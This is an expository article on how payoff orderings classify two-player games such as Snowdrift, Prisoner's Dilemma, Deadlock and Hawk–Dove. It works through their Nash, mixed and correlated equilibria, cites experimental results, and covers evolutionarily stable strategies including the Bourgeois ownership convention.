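# Snowdrift and Deadlock Games: How Payoff Orderings Classify Two-Player Contests and Fix Their Nash Equilibria

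## Two players, two moves and four payoffs

The Snowdrift game and Deadlock are standard models in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Each game has two players, who can either cooperate or defect, meaning refuse to cooperate. The games differ in how the players rank the four possible outcomes. In the Snowdrift game, also called Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so a player wants to defect only if the other cooperates. In Deadlock, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player also does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both players end up with mutual defection when they would have preferred mutual cooperation. Biologists use these games to model animals fighting over food or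 territory, and political scientists use them to model arms races and standoffs between states.

### The payoff table

Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, define a game by its players, the moves open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of moves. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. It may stand for money or satisfaction when the players are people, and it usually stands for reproductive success when they are animals, which need not choose consciously. The players move at the same time, so neither knows the other's move when choosing.

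If both players have the same moves and the same payoffs, the game is symmetric and four numbers describe it completely. The usual letters for them are T, R, P and S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains them as temptation (the payoff for defecting against a cooperator), reward (for mutual cooperation), punishment (for mutual defection) and the sucker payoff (for cooperating against a defector). One player picks a row and the other a column, and Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

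| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
| **Row defects** | T, S | P, P |

The four words suit the Prisoner's Dilemma but can mislead in other games. In Deadlock, for instance, both players prefer the "punishment" to the "reward". The letters only mark cells of the table.

Take T = 4, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
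|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best reply to an opponent's move is the move with the highest payoff against it. If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so Row's best reply is to defect. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so defecting is again the best reply. A dominant strategy is a move that gives a player a higher payoff than the other move whatever the opponent does. Defecting is dominant for Row and, because the table is symmetric, for Column as well. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

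This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story with the same structure. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and promises each one freedom for confessing if the other stays silent. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

Row can make this decision without knowing Column's payoffs. If Row has a dominant strategy and Column does not, Column must know how Row ranks the outcomes, and trust Row to act on that ranking, before picking a best reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this case as a separate, weaker version of the dilemma. The case comes up regularly when the two players rank the outcomes differently, as a strong animal and a weak one often do.

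### Nash equilibrium and mixed strategies

Dominance settles some games but not others. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, John Nash (1951) defined a more general idea, the equilibrium point, now called a Nash equilibrium. It is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

A cell in the table is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching moves alone. In the numerical example, switching from mutual cooperation raises a player's payoff from 2 to 4, so that cell is not an equilibrium. Where one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator can go from 0 to 1 by switching, which rules out those two cells. Switching from mutual defection lowers a player's payoff from 1 to 0, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. As a shortcut for such cases, Nash noted that no equilibrium can contain a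 dominated strategy, meaning one that yields a lower payoff than some alternative whatever the others do.

The definition covers only changes by one player at a time, so mutual defection in the example is still an equilibrium even though both players would gain if they switched to cooperating together.

So far each player has picked one move for certain, which is a pure strategy. In a mixed strategy, a player lets chance decide, for example by cooperating with probability 0.3 and defecting with probability 0.7. A Nash equilibrium in which the players randomise is a mixed equilibrium. Some games, such as Matching Pennies, have no other kind. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ, so in every cell the loser wants to switch. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if mixed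 strategies are allowed. Symmetric games with two moves always have at least one in pure strategies.

All of this concerns a single round, which game theorists call the stage game. If the same players repeat it, a strategy is a plan that specifies a move for every possible history of earlier rounds. Such plans can support behaviour that is not an equilibrium of the stage game.

### Two comparisons fix the best replies

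Row's best replies depend on only two comparisons, T against R if Column cooperates and S against P if Column defects. Row never has to compare T with P, or R with S, because those payoffs belong to different moves by Column, which Row does not control. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, state that in every game with two players and two moves, symmetric or not, the number and type of equilibria depend only on the pairs of payoffs that each player compares.

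Each comparison can go two ways, so a symmetric game has one of four patterns of best reply.

**T > R and P > S: always defect.** Defecting is dominant for both players, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

**When T > R and S > P, each player's best reply is the opposite of the opponent's move.** Mutual cooperation is unstable because either player gains T − R by defecting, and mutual defection is unstable because either player gains S − P by cooperating. Both cells in which one player cooperates and the other defects are equilibria, and the players disagree about which is better. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player cooperates with the probability that gives the opponent's two moves the same expected payoff. The Snowdrift game has this pattern. *Game-theoretical description of the go-or-grow dichotomy in tumor development* finds the Snowdrift ordering even among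 players that cannot reason, in a model of two tumour cells that can each migrate or stay and divide. If moving lowers a cell's payoff by little enough relative to the benefit, one cell leaves and the other stays and does best, and small initial differences between the cells determine which one leaves.

**When R > T and P > S**, each player does best by making the same move as the opponent. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and there is again a mixed equilibrium. The usual example is the Stag Hunt, which comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave and hunt hare alone. Each does best to hunt stag if the other does, and hare otherwise.

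When **R > T and S > P**, cooperating is dominant and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. These games are called Harmony games and pose the players no problem.

If T equals R or P equals S, a player is indifferent between the two moves against one of the opponent's moves, and the game lies on the border between two patterns. Such ties require two payoffs to be exactly equal, so they rarely matter in applications.

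### The comparison that separates the Prisoner's Dilemma from Deadlock

Whether R or P is larger does not affect any best reply. If P rises from 1 to 3 in the numerical table and the other payoffs stay the same, Row still prefers 4 to 2 against a cooperator and now prefers 3 to 0 against a defector. Defecting is still dominant, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But the game has become a Deadlock, because mutual defection now gives each player 3 while mutual cooperation gives each 2.

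A result in Szabó and Fáth also shows why the Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock have the same equilibrium. Adding a constant to all of Row's payoffs against one of Column's moves leaves the game's equilibria unchanged, because Row gets the constant whichever move Row makes. Suppose each player in the original game, with payoffs of 4, 2, 1 and 0, gets a bonus of 1.5 whenever the opponent defects. P rises to 2.5 and S to 1.5. The gains from switching moves stay the same, but P now exceeds R, which turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Deadlock.

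Mutual defection is the equilibrium in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock, but it is Pareto efficient only in Deadlock. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. An enforceable agreement to cooperate would help both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma and hurt both in Deadlock. Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues (2021), in *Classification by decomposition*, criticize an earlier scheme for sorting games by their equilibria alone, because they consider these two games vastly different. Their criticism seems right if the goal is to find out whether a conflict has a remedy, but the equilibrium is enough to predict what two players will do in a single round.

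A player's payoff ordering is that player's ranking of all four payoffs from best to worst. Five orderings, or small families of orderings, have standard names:

| Game | Payoff ordering | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | Defect | Cooperate | One defects, the other cooperates (two equilibria) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (PD) | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
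| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Stag Hunt | R > {T, P} > S | Cooperate | Defect | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Harmony | R > {T, S} > P | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |

Payoffs in braces can come in either order. The list is incomplete because several rankings share each pattern of best replies. For example, games in which S is greater than R, so that a player who yields does better than one who shares, can have the same best replies as the Snowdrift game.

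### Ranks and sizes

A payoff ordering is ordinal information, meaning that it ranks the payoffs without showing how far apart they are. The ordering is enough to find every pure equilibrium, because we only need to check whether a player gains by switching moves. Finding a mixed equilibrium also requires cardinal information, the sizes of the payoffs, because a player facing a randomising opponent receives an average that depends on those sizes.

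In a Snowdrift game with T = 4, R = 2, S = 0 and P = −2, each player cooperates half the time in the mixed equilibrium. If P falls to −6, the payoff ordering and the two pure equilibria stay the same, but each player cooperates three quarters of the time in the mixed equilibrium. This probability depends on how S − P, the gain from yielding to a defector, compares with T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator.

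Payoff sizes can matter in a Prisoner's Dilemma too. With T = 10, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, two players who always cooperate get 2 each. If each tosses a fair coin to choose a move instead, all four outcomes are equally likely and each player averages 3.25. Some writers exclude such cases from the definition by also requiring R to be at least the average of T and S. The payoffs 4, 2, 1 and 0 just meet this condition.

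Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes the unit and zero point of the scale without changing the game. Mengesha, Sun and Roy (2026) therefore set R to 1 and P to 0 in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms*, which leaves two numbers to describe a symmetric game.

### One number for a contest

For a fight over a prize, it is more convenient to fix the scale with the other two payoffs, setting S to 0 and T to 1. The cooperative move is Dove (yield or share) and the other is Hawk (escalate). Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019), in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, give the prize a value of 1. Two Doves get 1/2 each, so R = 1/2. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole prize and the Dove gets nothing, so T = 1 and S = 0.

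That leaves P, a player's expected fighting payoff: what the player receives on average, after costs, when both play Hawk. T is larger than R from the outset, so the best reply to a Dove is always Hawk, which rules out the Stag Hunt and Harmony. The rest depends on where P falls:

| Expected fighting payoff (P) | Payoff ordering | Game the player faces |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | T > R > S > P | Snowdrift |
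| Between 0 and 1/2 | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | T > P > R > S | Deadlock |

When P is below 0, fighting is worse than getting nothing, so a player who expects a Hawk should play Dove. When P is above 0, fighting is better than yielding, and Hawk is dominant. When P is above 1/2, the player expects more from a fight than from a peaceful split. P is always less than 1, because even an animal certain to win loses something by fighting. The earlier numerical table shows the same contest with a prize of 4, so its P of 1 is a quarter of the prize, and the P of 3 that turned it into a Deadlock is three quarters.

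The rule applies to each player separately. Hall and colleagues write μA and μB for the expected fighting payoffs of players A and B, which are equal only if the players are evenly matched. If A is much stronger, μA can be above 1/2 while μB is below 0. In the same fight, A then faces a Deadlock game and B faces a Snowdrift game.

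## Two drivers at a snowdrift

Two drivers heading home in a blizzard reach a snowdrift from opposite sides. Each can get out and shovel or stay in the warm car. If both shovel, they share the work and both get home. If only one shovels, that driver does all the work and both get home. If both stay in their cars, neither gets home until the snow melts. Each driver would most like to stay in the car while the other shovels, but would rather shovel alone than remain stuck.

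Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007), in *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, trace the story to the economist Robert Sugden, author of *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation, and Welfare* (1986). Hauert, in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, cites both Sugden and his own 2004 paper with Michael Doebeli. The details vary, but the payoffs are the same in every version. Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, put both people in the same car, and Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms*, have them share a driveway.

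Researchers studied this payoff ordering under other names before the snowdrift story existed. Political scientists and economists knew it as Chicken, after a dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Biologists had studied it as Hawk–Dove since the 1970s. In those versions the cooperative move is to give way, whereas at the snowdrift it is to do a job that both drivers need done. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner’s Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, write that biologists had paid much less attention to the snowdrift version, and that it may apply widely in nature.

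Hauert gives the example of bacteria that secrete an enzyme to destroy penicillin. Making the enzyme takes resources, and the enzyme protects a bacterium's neighbours as well as the bacterium itself. Near other producers, a bacterium gains by making less of the enzyme and multiplying faster, but on its own it needs the enzyme to survive. Kümmerli and colleagues suggest a human case. Two scientists who have finished a joint project would each like the other to do most of the writing, but either would probably write the whole paper rather than leave it unwritten.

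### Benefit and cost

Let b be the benefit of getting home and c the total cost of clearing the road. Two drivers who both shovel pay c/2 each, and a driver who shovels alone pays all of c:

| | Column shovels | Column stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shovels** | b − c/2, b − c/2 | b − c, b |
| **Row stays in the car** | b, b − c | 0, 0 |

So T = b, R = b − c/2, S = b − c and P = 0. The first three always come in the order T > R > S, because each is c/2 less than the one before. The game therefore depends on where P falls among them. If b is greater than c, S is positive and P comes last, which is the Snowdrift ordering.

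As Doebeli and Hauert note, the same table becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma when c lies between b and 2b. Shovelling alone then costs more than getting home is worth, so S falls below P, but half the work is still worth doing, so R stays above P. Zimmaro and colleagues leave out costs above 2b as trivial, because the work then costs more than the two drivers together gain from it. That case is a Deadlock: even half the work is not worth the trip, and both drivers are better off staying in their cars. With b = 4, the three games look like this:

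| Cost c | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Snowdrift |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 10 | 4 | −1 | −6 | 0 | Deadlock |

Biologists usually write the Prisoner's Dilemma with a different table, in which a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b and gets nothing back. Each player then receives b − c if both cooperate, and a cooperator who meets a defector receives −c. In the Snowdrift game, a cooperator also benefits from the work, and two cooperators split the cost.

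### Two equilibria in which one driver shovels

With b = 4 and c = 2, the table is:

| | Column shovels | Column stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shovels** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Row stays in the car** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both drivers shovel, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by getting back into the car, so this cell is not an equilibrium. The cell in which both stay is not an equilibrium either, because either driver can go from 0 to 2 by shoveling. If Row shovels and Column stays, Row would drop from 2 to 0 by stopping, and Column would drop from 4 to 3 by helping. Neither gains by switching, so this cell is an equilibrium, and so is the cell with the roles reversed.

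The same two cells are equilibria whenever b is greater than c. The road gets cleared in both, and nothing in the table favours one over the other. If each driver waits for the other to shovel, both stay stuck and get 0.

### The mixed equilibrium, step by step

The third equilibrium is mixed. Suppose that Column shovels with probability p. Row's expected payoffs are then:

- for shovelling, p(b − c/2) + (1 − p)(b − c), which simplifies to b − c + pc/2
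- for staying in the car, pb + (1 − p) × 0, which is pb

Row is willing to randomise only if these two are equal. If one were higher, Row would do better to choose that move every time. Setting them equal gives

b − c + pc/2 = pb

b − c = p(b − c/2)

p = 2(b − c)/(2b − c)

Column must shovel with this probability to make Row indifferent. The table is symmetric, so Row must shovel with the same probability to make Column indifferent. When both do so, neither can gain by changing, so their mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Doebeli and Hauert write the same result as 1 − c/(2b − c).

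The same steps work for any Snowdrift game. Row is indifferent when p(T − R), the expected gain from exploiting a cooperator, equals (1 − p)(S − P), the expected gain from yielding to a defector. Solving for p gives

p = (S − P)/[(S − P) + (T − R)]

For the drivers, S − P is b − c and T − R is c/2. Each driver's payoffs determine the probability with which the other must shovel, so if the drivers had different costs, each one's chance of shovelling would depend on the other's cost.

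With b = 4 and c = 2, each driver shovels with probability 2/3. Shovelling then has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2 = 8/3, and staying in the car has the same expected payoff, 2/3 × 4 = 8/3. The drivers choose independently, so both shovel 4 times in 9, exactly one shovels 4 times in 9, and both stay in their cars 1 time in 9.

### What the mixed equilibrium wastes

Each driver averages 8/3 in the mixed equilibrium, compared with 3 if both always shovelled. The whole difference comes from the 1 time in 9 when neither shovels. Whenever the road gets cleared, the two payoffs add up to 6, whether the drivers share the work (3 + 3) or one does it all (4 + 2). If neither shovels, both get 0. The pair therefore loses 6/9 = 2/3 on average, or 1/3 each. For general b and c, the loss per driver is c²/[2(2b − c)].

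The loss grows quickly as the work gets harder. With b still at 4:

| Cost c | Chance that a driver shovels | Chance that both stay | Payoff in the mixed equilibrium | Payoff if both shovel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 3.43 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 2.67 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.60 | 2.50 |
| 3.9 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.05 |

As c approaches b, a driver gains less from shovelling alone, so even a small chance that the other will shovel makes staying in the car just as good. At a cost of 3.9, drivers in the mixed equilibrium remain stuck nine times in ten, although either would still gain by clearing the road alone. The payoff ordering and the two pure equilibria are the same as at a cost of 1, but play in the mixed equilibrium is close to the mutual defection of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The chance of shovelling falls to 0 when c reaches b.

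The mixed equilibrium is also only weakly self-enforcing. If Column shovels with probability 2/3, Row gets 8/3 from shovelling, from staying, and from any mixture. Row therefore loses nothing by never shovelling, and if Column expects that, Column's best reply is to shovel every time. The pure equilibria are strict, meaning that a driver who switches alone does worse. The shoveller would lose 2 and the other driver would lose 1.

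The mixed equilibrium is the only one in which both drivers use the same strategy. Two strangers who cannot talk and cannot tell whose job it is to shovel have no obvious way to settle on either pure equilibrium. Iyer and Killingback add that the mixed equilibrium is the only evolutionarily stable one when a single large population plays the game.

### Tossing a coin for the shovel

The drivers can avoid the waste if they both see the same coin toss and agree that Row shovels on heads and Column on tails. Each driver then gets 4 half the time and 2 half the time, an average of 3. Mutual shovelling gives the same payoff but is not an equilibrium.

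No one has to enforce the agreement, because both drivers prefer to follow it even after they know how the coin landed. The driver who loses the toss expects the other to stay in the car, and so gets 2 for shovelling and 0 for refusing. The driver who wins expects the other to shovel, and so gets 4 for staying in the car and 3 for helping.

The coin does as well as mutual shovelling because T + S = 2R in this table: b + (b − c) = 2(b − c/2). One driver alone does the same total work as two together, so the pair's combined payoff depends only on whether the road gets cleared. No arrangement can give both drivers more than 3 on average.

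The coin is a simple case of a correlated equilibrium, which Aumann (1974) introduced in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. Forges and Ray (2024) describe the idea in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* with a mediator who picks a pair of moves at random, using probabilities that both players know, and privately recommends to each player their move from the pair. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but a mediator can also link the two players' moves, which the players cannot do by randomising independently.

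Private recommendations can give players more than a coin flip does when T + S is less than 2R. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) uses a Chicken game with T = 9, R = 7, S = 3 and P = 0. The mixed equilibrium gives each player 5.4 on average, and a coin flip gives 6. A mediator can instead choose with equal probability among three outcomes: only Row defects, only Column defects, or both cooperate. If the mediator tells Row to defect, Row knows that Column will cooperate, and gets 9 by obeying instead of 7. If the mediator tells Row to cooperate, Column is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so Row averages 5 by obeying and 4.5 by defecting. Row therefore obeys in both cases. The same holds for Column, and each averages 6⅓. The recommendations must be private because Row would defect if Row knew that both had been told to cooperate.

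Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, justified correlated equilibrium without assuming a mediator. If players assign probabilities to everything, including each other's choices, start from the same prior probabilities, and each maximise expected payoff, their play must form a correlated equilibrium. The assumption of common priors is disputed. Duffy and Feltovich report the economist Faruk Gul's objection that such priors are hard to justify unless something earlier in the game has produced them. The assumption is easy to accept for two drivers watching the same coin, but much harder for strangers with nothing to observe in common.

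### How people play

Kümmerli and colleagues had 96 students at the University of Lausanne play in anonymous pairs, with 24 pairs assigned to the Snowdrift game and 24 to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The students chose their moves by holding up cards marked C or D. Each pair played 12 rounds without knowing when the game would end. The Snowdrift payoffs were T = 300, R = 200, S = 100 and P = 0, which correspond to b = 300 and c = 200. With these payoffs, players in the mixed equilibrium of a single round cooperate half the time. The students cooperated 48% of the time, which was not significantly different from that prediction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 400, 300, 0 and −100, they cooperated 29% of the time, although the prediction for a single round is zero.

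An average cooperation rate near 50% in the Snowdrift game is limited evidence for the mixed equilibrium, because it fits turn-taking as well as it fits independent randomising. Two players who took turns shovelling would also cooperate exactly half the time, and because T + S = 2R, they would earn as much as if they always shared the work.

Some players did seem to react to earlier rounds. Kümmerli and colleagues classified 12 of the 48 Snowdrift players as using something like Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and 17 as using something like Pavlov, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. They sorted players by how often each one cooperated after defecting against a cooperator, and two such occasions were enough to classify someone. With only two, a player who tossed a coin every round would be placed in one of the groups half the time.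 But the players in both groups earned more than the rest, which suggests that the sorting reflects real differences in how people played.

The prizes may also have affected play. The students played for Monopoly money, and only the four highest scorers in each game won cash, between 10 and 40 Swiss francs. Kümmerli and colleagues acknowledge that paying everyone by score might have changed how often the students cooperated.

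Duffy and Feltovich ran a cleaner test of the single round, because their subjects kept changing opponents and so had little chance to take turns. In their Chicken game, the mixed equilibrium has each player cooperate 60% of the time. In the rounds without recommendations, it described behaviour fairly well, though not perfectly. In the other rounds, subjects received private recommendations from one of four known distributions:

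| Recommendations | Both defect | Exactly one defects | Both cooperate | Average payoff if both obey | Correlated equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| Good | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 6.33 | Yes |
| Bad | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Very good | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6.8 | No |

The "Nash" recommendations work like the drivers' coin. Subjects followed these and the "good" recommendations more often than the "very good" and "bad" ones. The "very good" recommendations would give the highest payoffs if both players obeyed, but a player told to cooperate can expect 8 from defecting and only about 6.6 from obeying. The "bad" recommendations are a correlated equilibrium, so a player who expects the other to obey should obey too. That was not enough to make subjects follow them as often as the "Nash" and "good" ones, apparently because they gave lower payoffs than the mixed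 equilibrium.

Duffy and Feltovich also describe a 2007 experiment by Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma, with payoffs of 48, 39, 9 and 3. Subjects obeyed recommendations about 80% of the time and earned well above the mixed-equilibrium payoff, though less than the 31.1 they would have averaged with full obedience. They typically obeyed even more often when they played against a computer program that always obeyed, so some of the disobedience among people was probably due to doubt that the other player would obey. Forges and Ray review more recent experiments and find that the vast majority of subjects follow a mediator's recommendations, but that it is hard to tell why.

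Other experiments add penalties to the game. Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013), in *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, compared mild and severe punishments that reduced the punisher's payoff by the same amount. Severe punishment had a clear advantage only when cooperation was very unlikely without sanctions. In the mixed equilibrium, cooperation is very unlikely when c is close to b.

All these predictions treat the money or points as the players' real payoffs, but people may also care about acting on what they believe. Zimmaro and colleagues model this by giving each player a weighted average of the material payoff and a psychological payoff, part of which comes from acting in line with one's stated belief about cooperation. With their values of b = 1/2 and c = 1/3, each player cooperates half the time in the ordinary mixed equilibrium. If the psychological payoff gets a tenth of the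 total weight, and half of that tenth rewards consistency, their formulas give two stable states. In one, the population professes belief in cooperation and cooperates two thirds of the time. In the other, it professes belief in defection and cooperates one third of the time. Players in an experiment could therefore be in equilibrium even if their cooperation rate is far from the mixed prediction, because the experimenter does not fully control their payoffs.

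## Two equally matched animals

Two animals of equal strength want the same piece of food, and each can escalate (Hawk) or hold back (Dove). Escalating counts as defecting, and it leads to injury only if both animals do it, whereas in the snowdrift game the burden of shoveling fell on whoever cooperated.

John Maynard Smith and George Price applied game theory to such contests in 1973. Biologists had long noticed that animals often settle disputes by display instead of dangerous fighting, and some explained this restraint as good for the species. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) extended the 1973 argument that selection among individuals can produce this restraint. Hall and colleagues trace the Hawk–Dove game to the 1973 paper and to Maynard Smith's later work.

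### The cost of a fight decides the game

Let the prize be worth 1, and let c be the total cost of a fight to the two animals together. Two Hawks then get 1 − c between them. Each is equally likely to win, so each has an expected fighting payoff of (1 − c)/2:

| | B plays Hawk | B plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Hawk** | (1 − c)/2, (1 − c)/2 | 1, 0 |
| **A plays Dove** | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

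If c is greater than 1, the expected fighting payoff is negative and the game is Snowdrift. If c is between 0 and 1, the payoff is between 0 and 1/2 and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both animals escalate every time.

At c = 1, an animal that meets a Hawk gets 0 whether it fights or yields. P and S are therefore equal, a case that none of the strict orderings covers. Two Hawks are in equilibrium, and so are a Hawk and a Dove, though the Dove would lose nothing by switching.

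Two equally matched animals each get half the prize on average, whether they share it or fight over it. If fighting also has a cost, c, they can never be in a Deadlock, because that would require an expected payoff from fighting above 1/2, and so a negative c.

### How often equal animals fight

When c is greater than 1, the game has the Snowdrift game's three equilibria. To find the mixed one, suppose the opponent plays Hawk with probability h. Hawk's expected payoff minus Dove's is then

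h(1 − c)/2 + (1 − h)/2 = (1 − ch)/2

The indifference condition sets this to 0, which gives h = 1/c.

With c = 1.3, a fight is worth −0.15 to each animal. In the mixed equilibrium, each plays Hawk about 77% of the time, so about 59% of meetings end in a fight. Each animal averages about 0.115, compared with 0.5 if they always shared, so fights use up more than three quarters of the prize's value.

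| Cost c | Game | Chance of Hawk | Chance of a fight | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | PD | 100% | 100% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | PD | 100% | 100% | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | Snowdrift | 91% | 83% | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | Snowdrift | 77% | 59% | 0.12 |
| 2 | Snowdrift | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 5 | Snowdrift | 20% | 4% | 0.40 |

The animals do worst when a fight costs about as much as the prize. Above that point, more dangerous fights leave them better off, because the chance of a fight, 1/c², falls faster than the cost rises. In the drivers' mixed equilibrium, by contrast, harder work meant a larger loss.

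### Evolutionarily stable strategies

If strategies are inherited and payoffs measure reproductive success, natural selection can lead a population to an equilibrium without any animal calculating it. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, define an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) as one that no mutant strategy can beat once the whole population has adopted it.

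The exact definition has two parts. Write E(J, I) for the payoff of strategy J against strategy I. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, either

- E(J, I) < E(I, I), so the mutant does worse than the residents against residents, or
- E(J, I) = E(I, I) and E(J, J) < E(I, J), so the mutant does equally well against residents but worse against other mutants.

With c = 1.3, neither a population of Doves nor a population of Hawks is stable. A mutant Hawk among Doves gets 1 while the Doves get 0.5, and a mutant Dove among Hawks gets 0 while the Hawks get −0.15.

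The second part of the definition is needed for the mix because every strategy earns the same against opponents that play Hawk with probability 1/c, so no mutant does worse at first. Against a mutant that plays Hawk with some other probability q, the mix earns (1 − cq)²/(2c) more than the mutant earns against itself. This difference is positive whenever q ≠ 1/c, so the mix is an ESS. Mutants with a higher q do worse because they fight each other too often, and mutants with a lower q do worse because they miss chances to exploit each other.

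### One population and two roles

The definition compares payoffs without describing how a population changes. The replicator equation adds that step. It assumes that the share of animals using a move grows at a rate equal to the move's payoff minus the population average. If h is now the share of Hawks, it changes at the rate

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − ch)/2

The share of Hawks, h, rises when it is below 1/c and falls when it is above, so a population that contains both moves ends up at the mix. The individuals need not randomise. With c = 1.3, a population also stays at the mix if 77% always play Hawk and 23% always play Dove. Taylor and Jonker (1978) proved that, under a technical condition, an ESS is stable when generations overlap and change is continuous. With separate generations, the population can overshoot the mix.

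The result changes if the animals occupy two distinguishable roles, such as owner and intruder, and each role meets only the other. Let h₁ be the share of Hawks among owners and h₂ the share among intruders. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, give the equations, which for a prize of 1 are

dh₁/dt = h₁(1 − h₁)(1 − ch₂)/2

dh₂/dt = h₂(1 − h₂)(1 − ch₁)/2

Each group now responds to the other group's share instead of its own. In an example that again uses c = 1.3, the groups start near the mix, with Hawk at 80% among owners and 74% among intruders. Owners meet fewer Hawks than the 77% at which both strategies do equally well, so Hawk gives them the higher payoff and spreads. Intruders meet more than 77%, so Dove spreads among them. The gap widens until all owners play Hawk and all intruders play Dove. If the intruders had started with more Hawks than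 the owners, the roles would have been reversed.

The mix is therefore a saddle point. If both groups start at exactly 80%, both fall back to 77%, but if they start at different levels, the difference grows. Near the mix, the difference grows at the rate (1 − 1/c)/2, and a deviation common to both groups shrinks at the same rate. The two pure equilibria are stable because an animal that switches alone in either one does worse. A single population cannot move towards them because it has no second group to differ from.

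### Labels and the Bourgeois strategy

The owner and intruder are equally strong and value the territory equally. Arriving first does not change the payoffs, but both animals can see which of them did and act on it. In what biologists call the Bourgeois strategy, an animal plays Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, describes how a visible difference such as prior ownership can settle a contest without a fight, and how this arrangement is evolutionarily stable.

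Suppose each animal is the owner in half its contests. Two Bourgeois animals never fight, and each averages 0.5, as if they always shared. With c = 1.3, a mutant that always plays Hawk against them gets 1 when it is the owner and −0.15 when it is not, an average of 0.425. A mutant that always plays Dove averages 0.25.

Bourgeois can also invade a population that plays the mix. A rare Bourgeois mutant averages 0.115 against the mix, the same as the other animals. But two Bourgeois mutants average 0.5 against each other, while an animal playing the mix averages only 0.385 against a Bourgeois opponent. So the mix fails the second part of the definition once animals can respond to the label.

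The label coordinates the animals in the same way that the coin coordinates the drivers. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that when roles do not affect payoffs, the stable outcomes of a contest are the symmetric correlated equilibria in which a player who disobeys its signal does strictly worse. Nature, rather than a mediator, assigns the roles. No label can change the outcome when c is below 1, because Hawk is then dominant in both roles.

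The payoffs don't favour owners, so the opposite rule, in which owners yield and intruders escalate, is just as stable whenever c is greater than 1. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, repeats Maynard Smith's example of a social spider, *Oecobius civitas*. A spider driven from its hole runs into another spider's web, the owner of that web runs into a third, and so on. Bourgeois behaviour is far more common in nature, possibly because real owners often have more at stake. A tutorial from Emory University gives the example of loons, whose resident males know the best nesting sites. If a territory is worth more than the cost of a fight to the resident but less than that cost to the intruder, respect for ownership is the only equilibrium.

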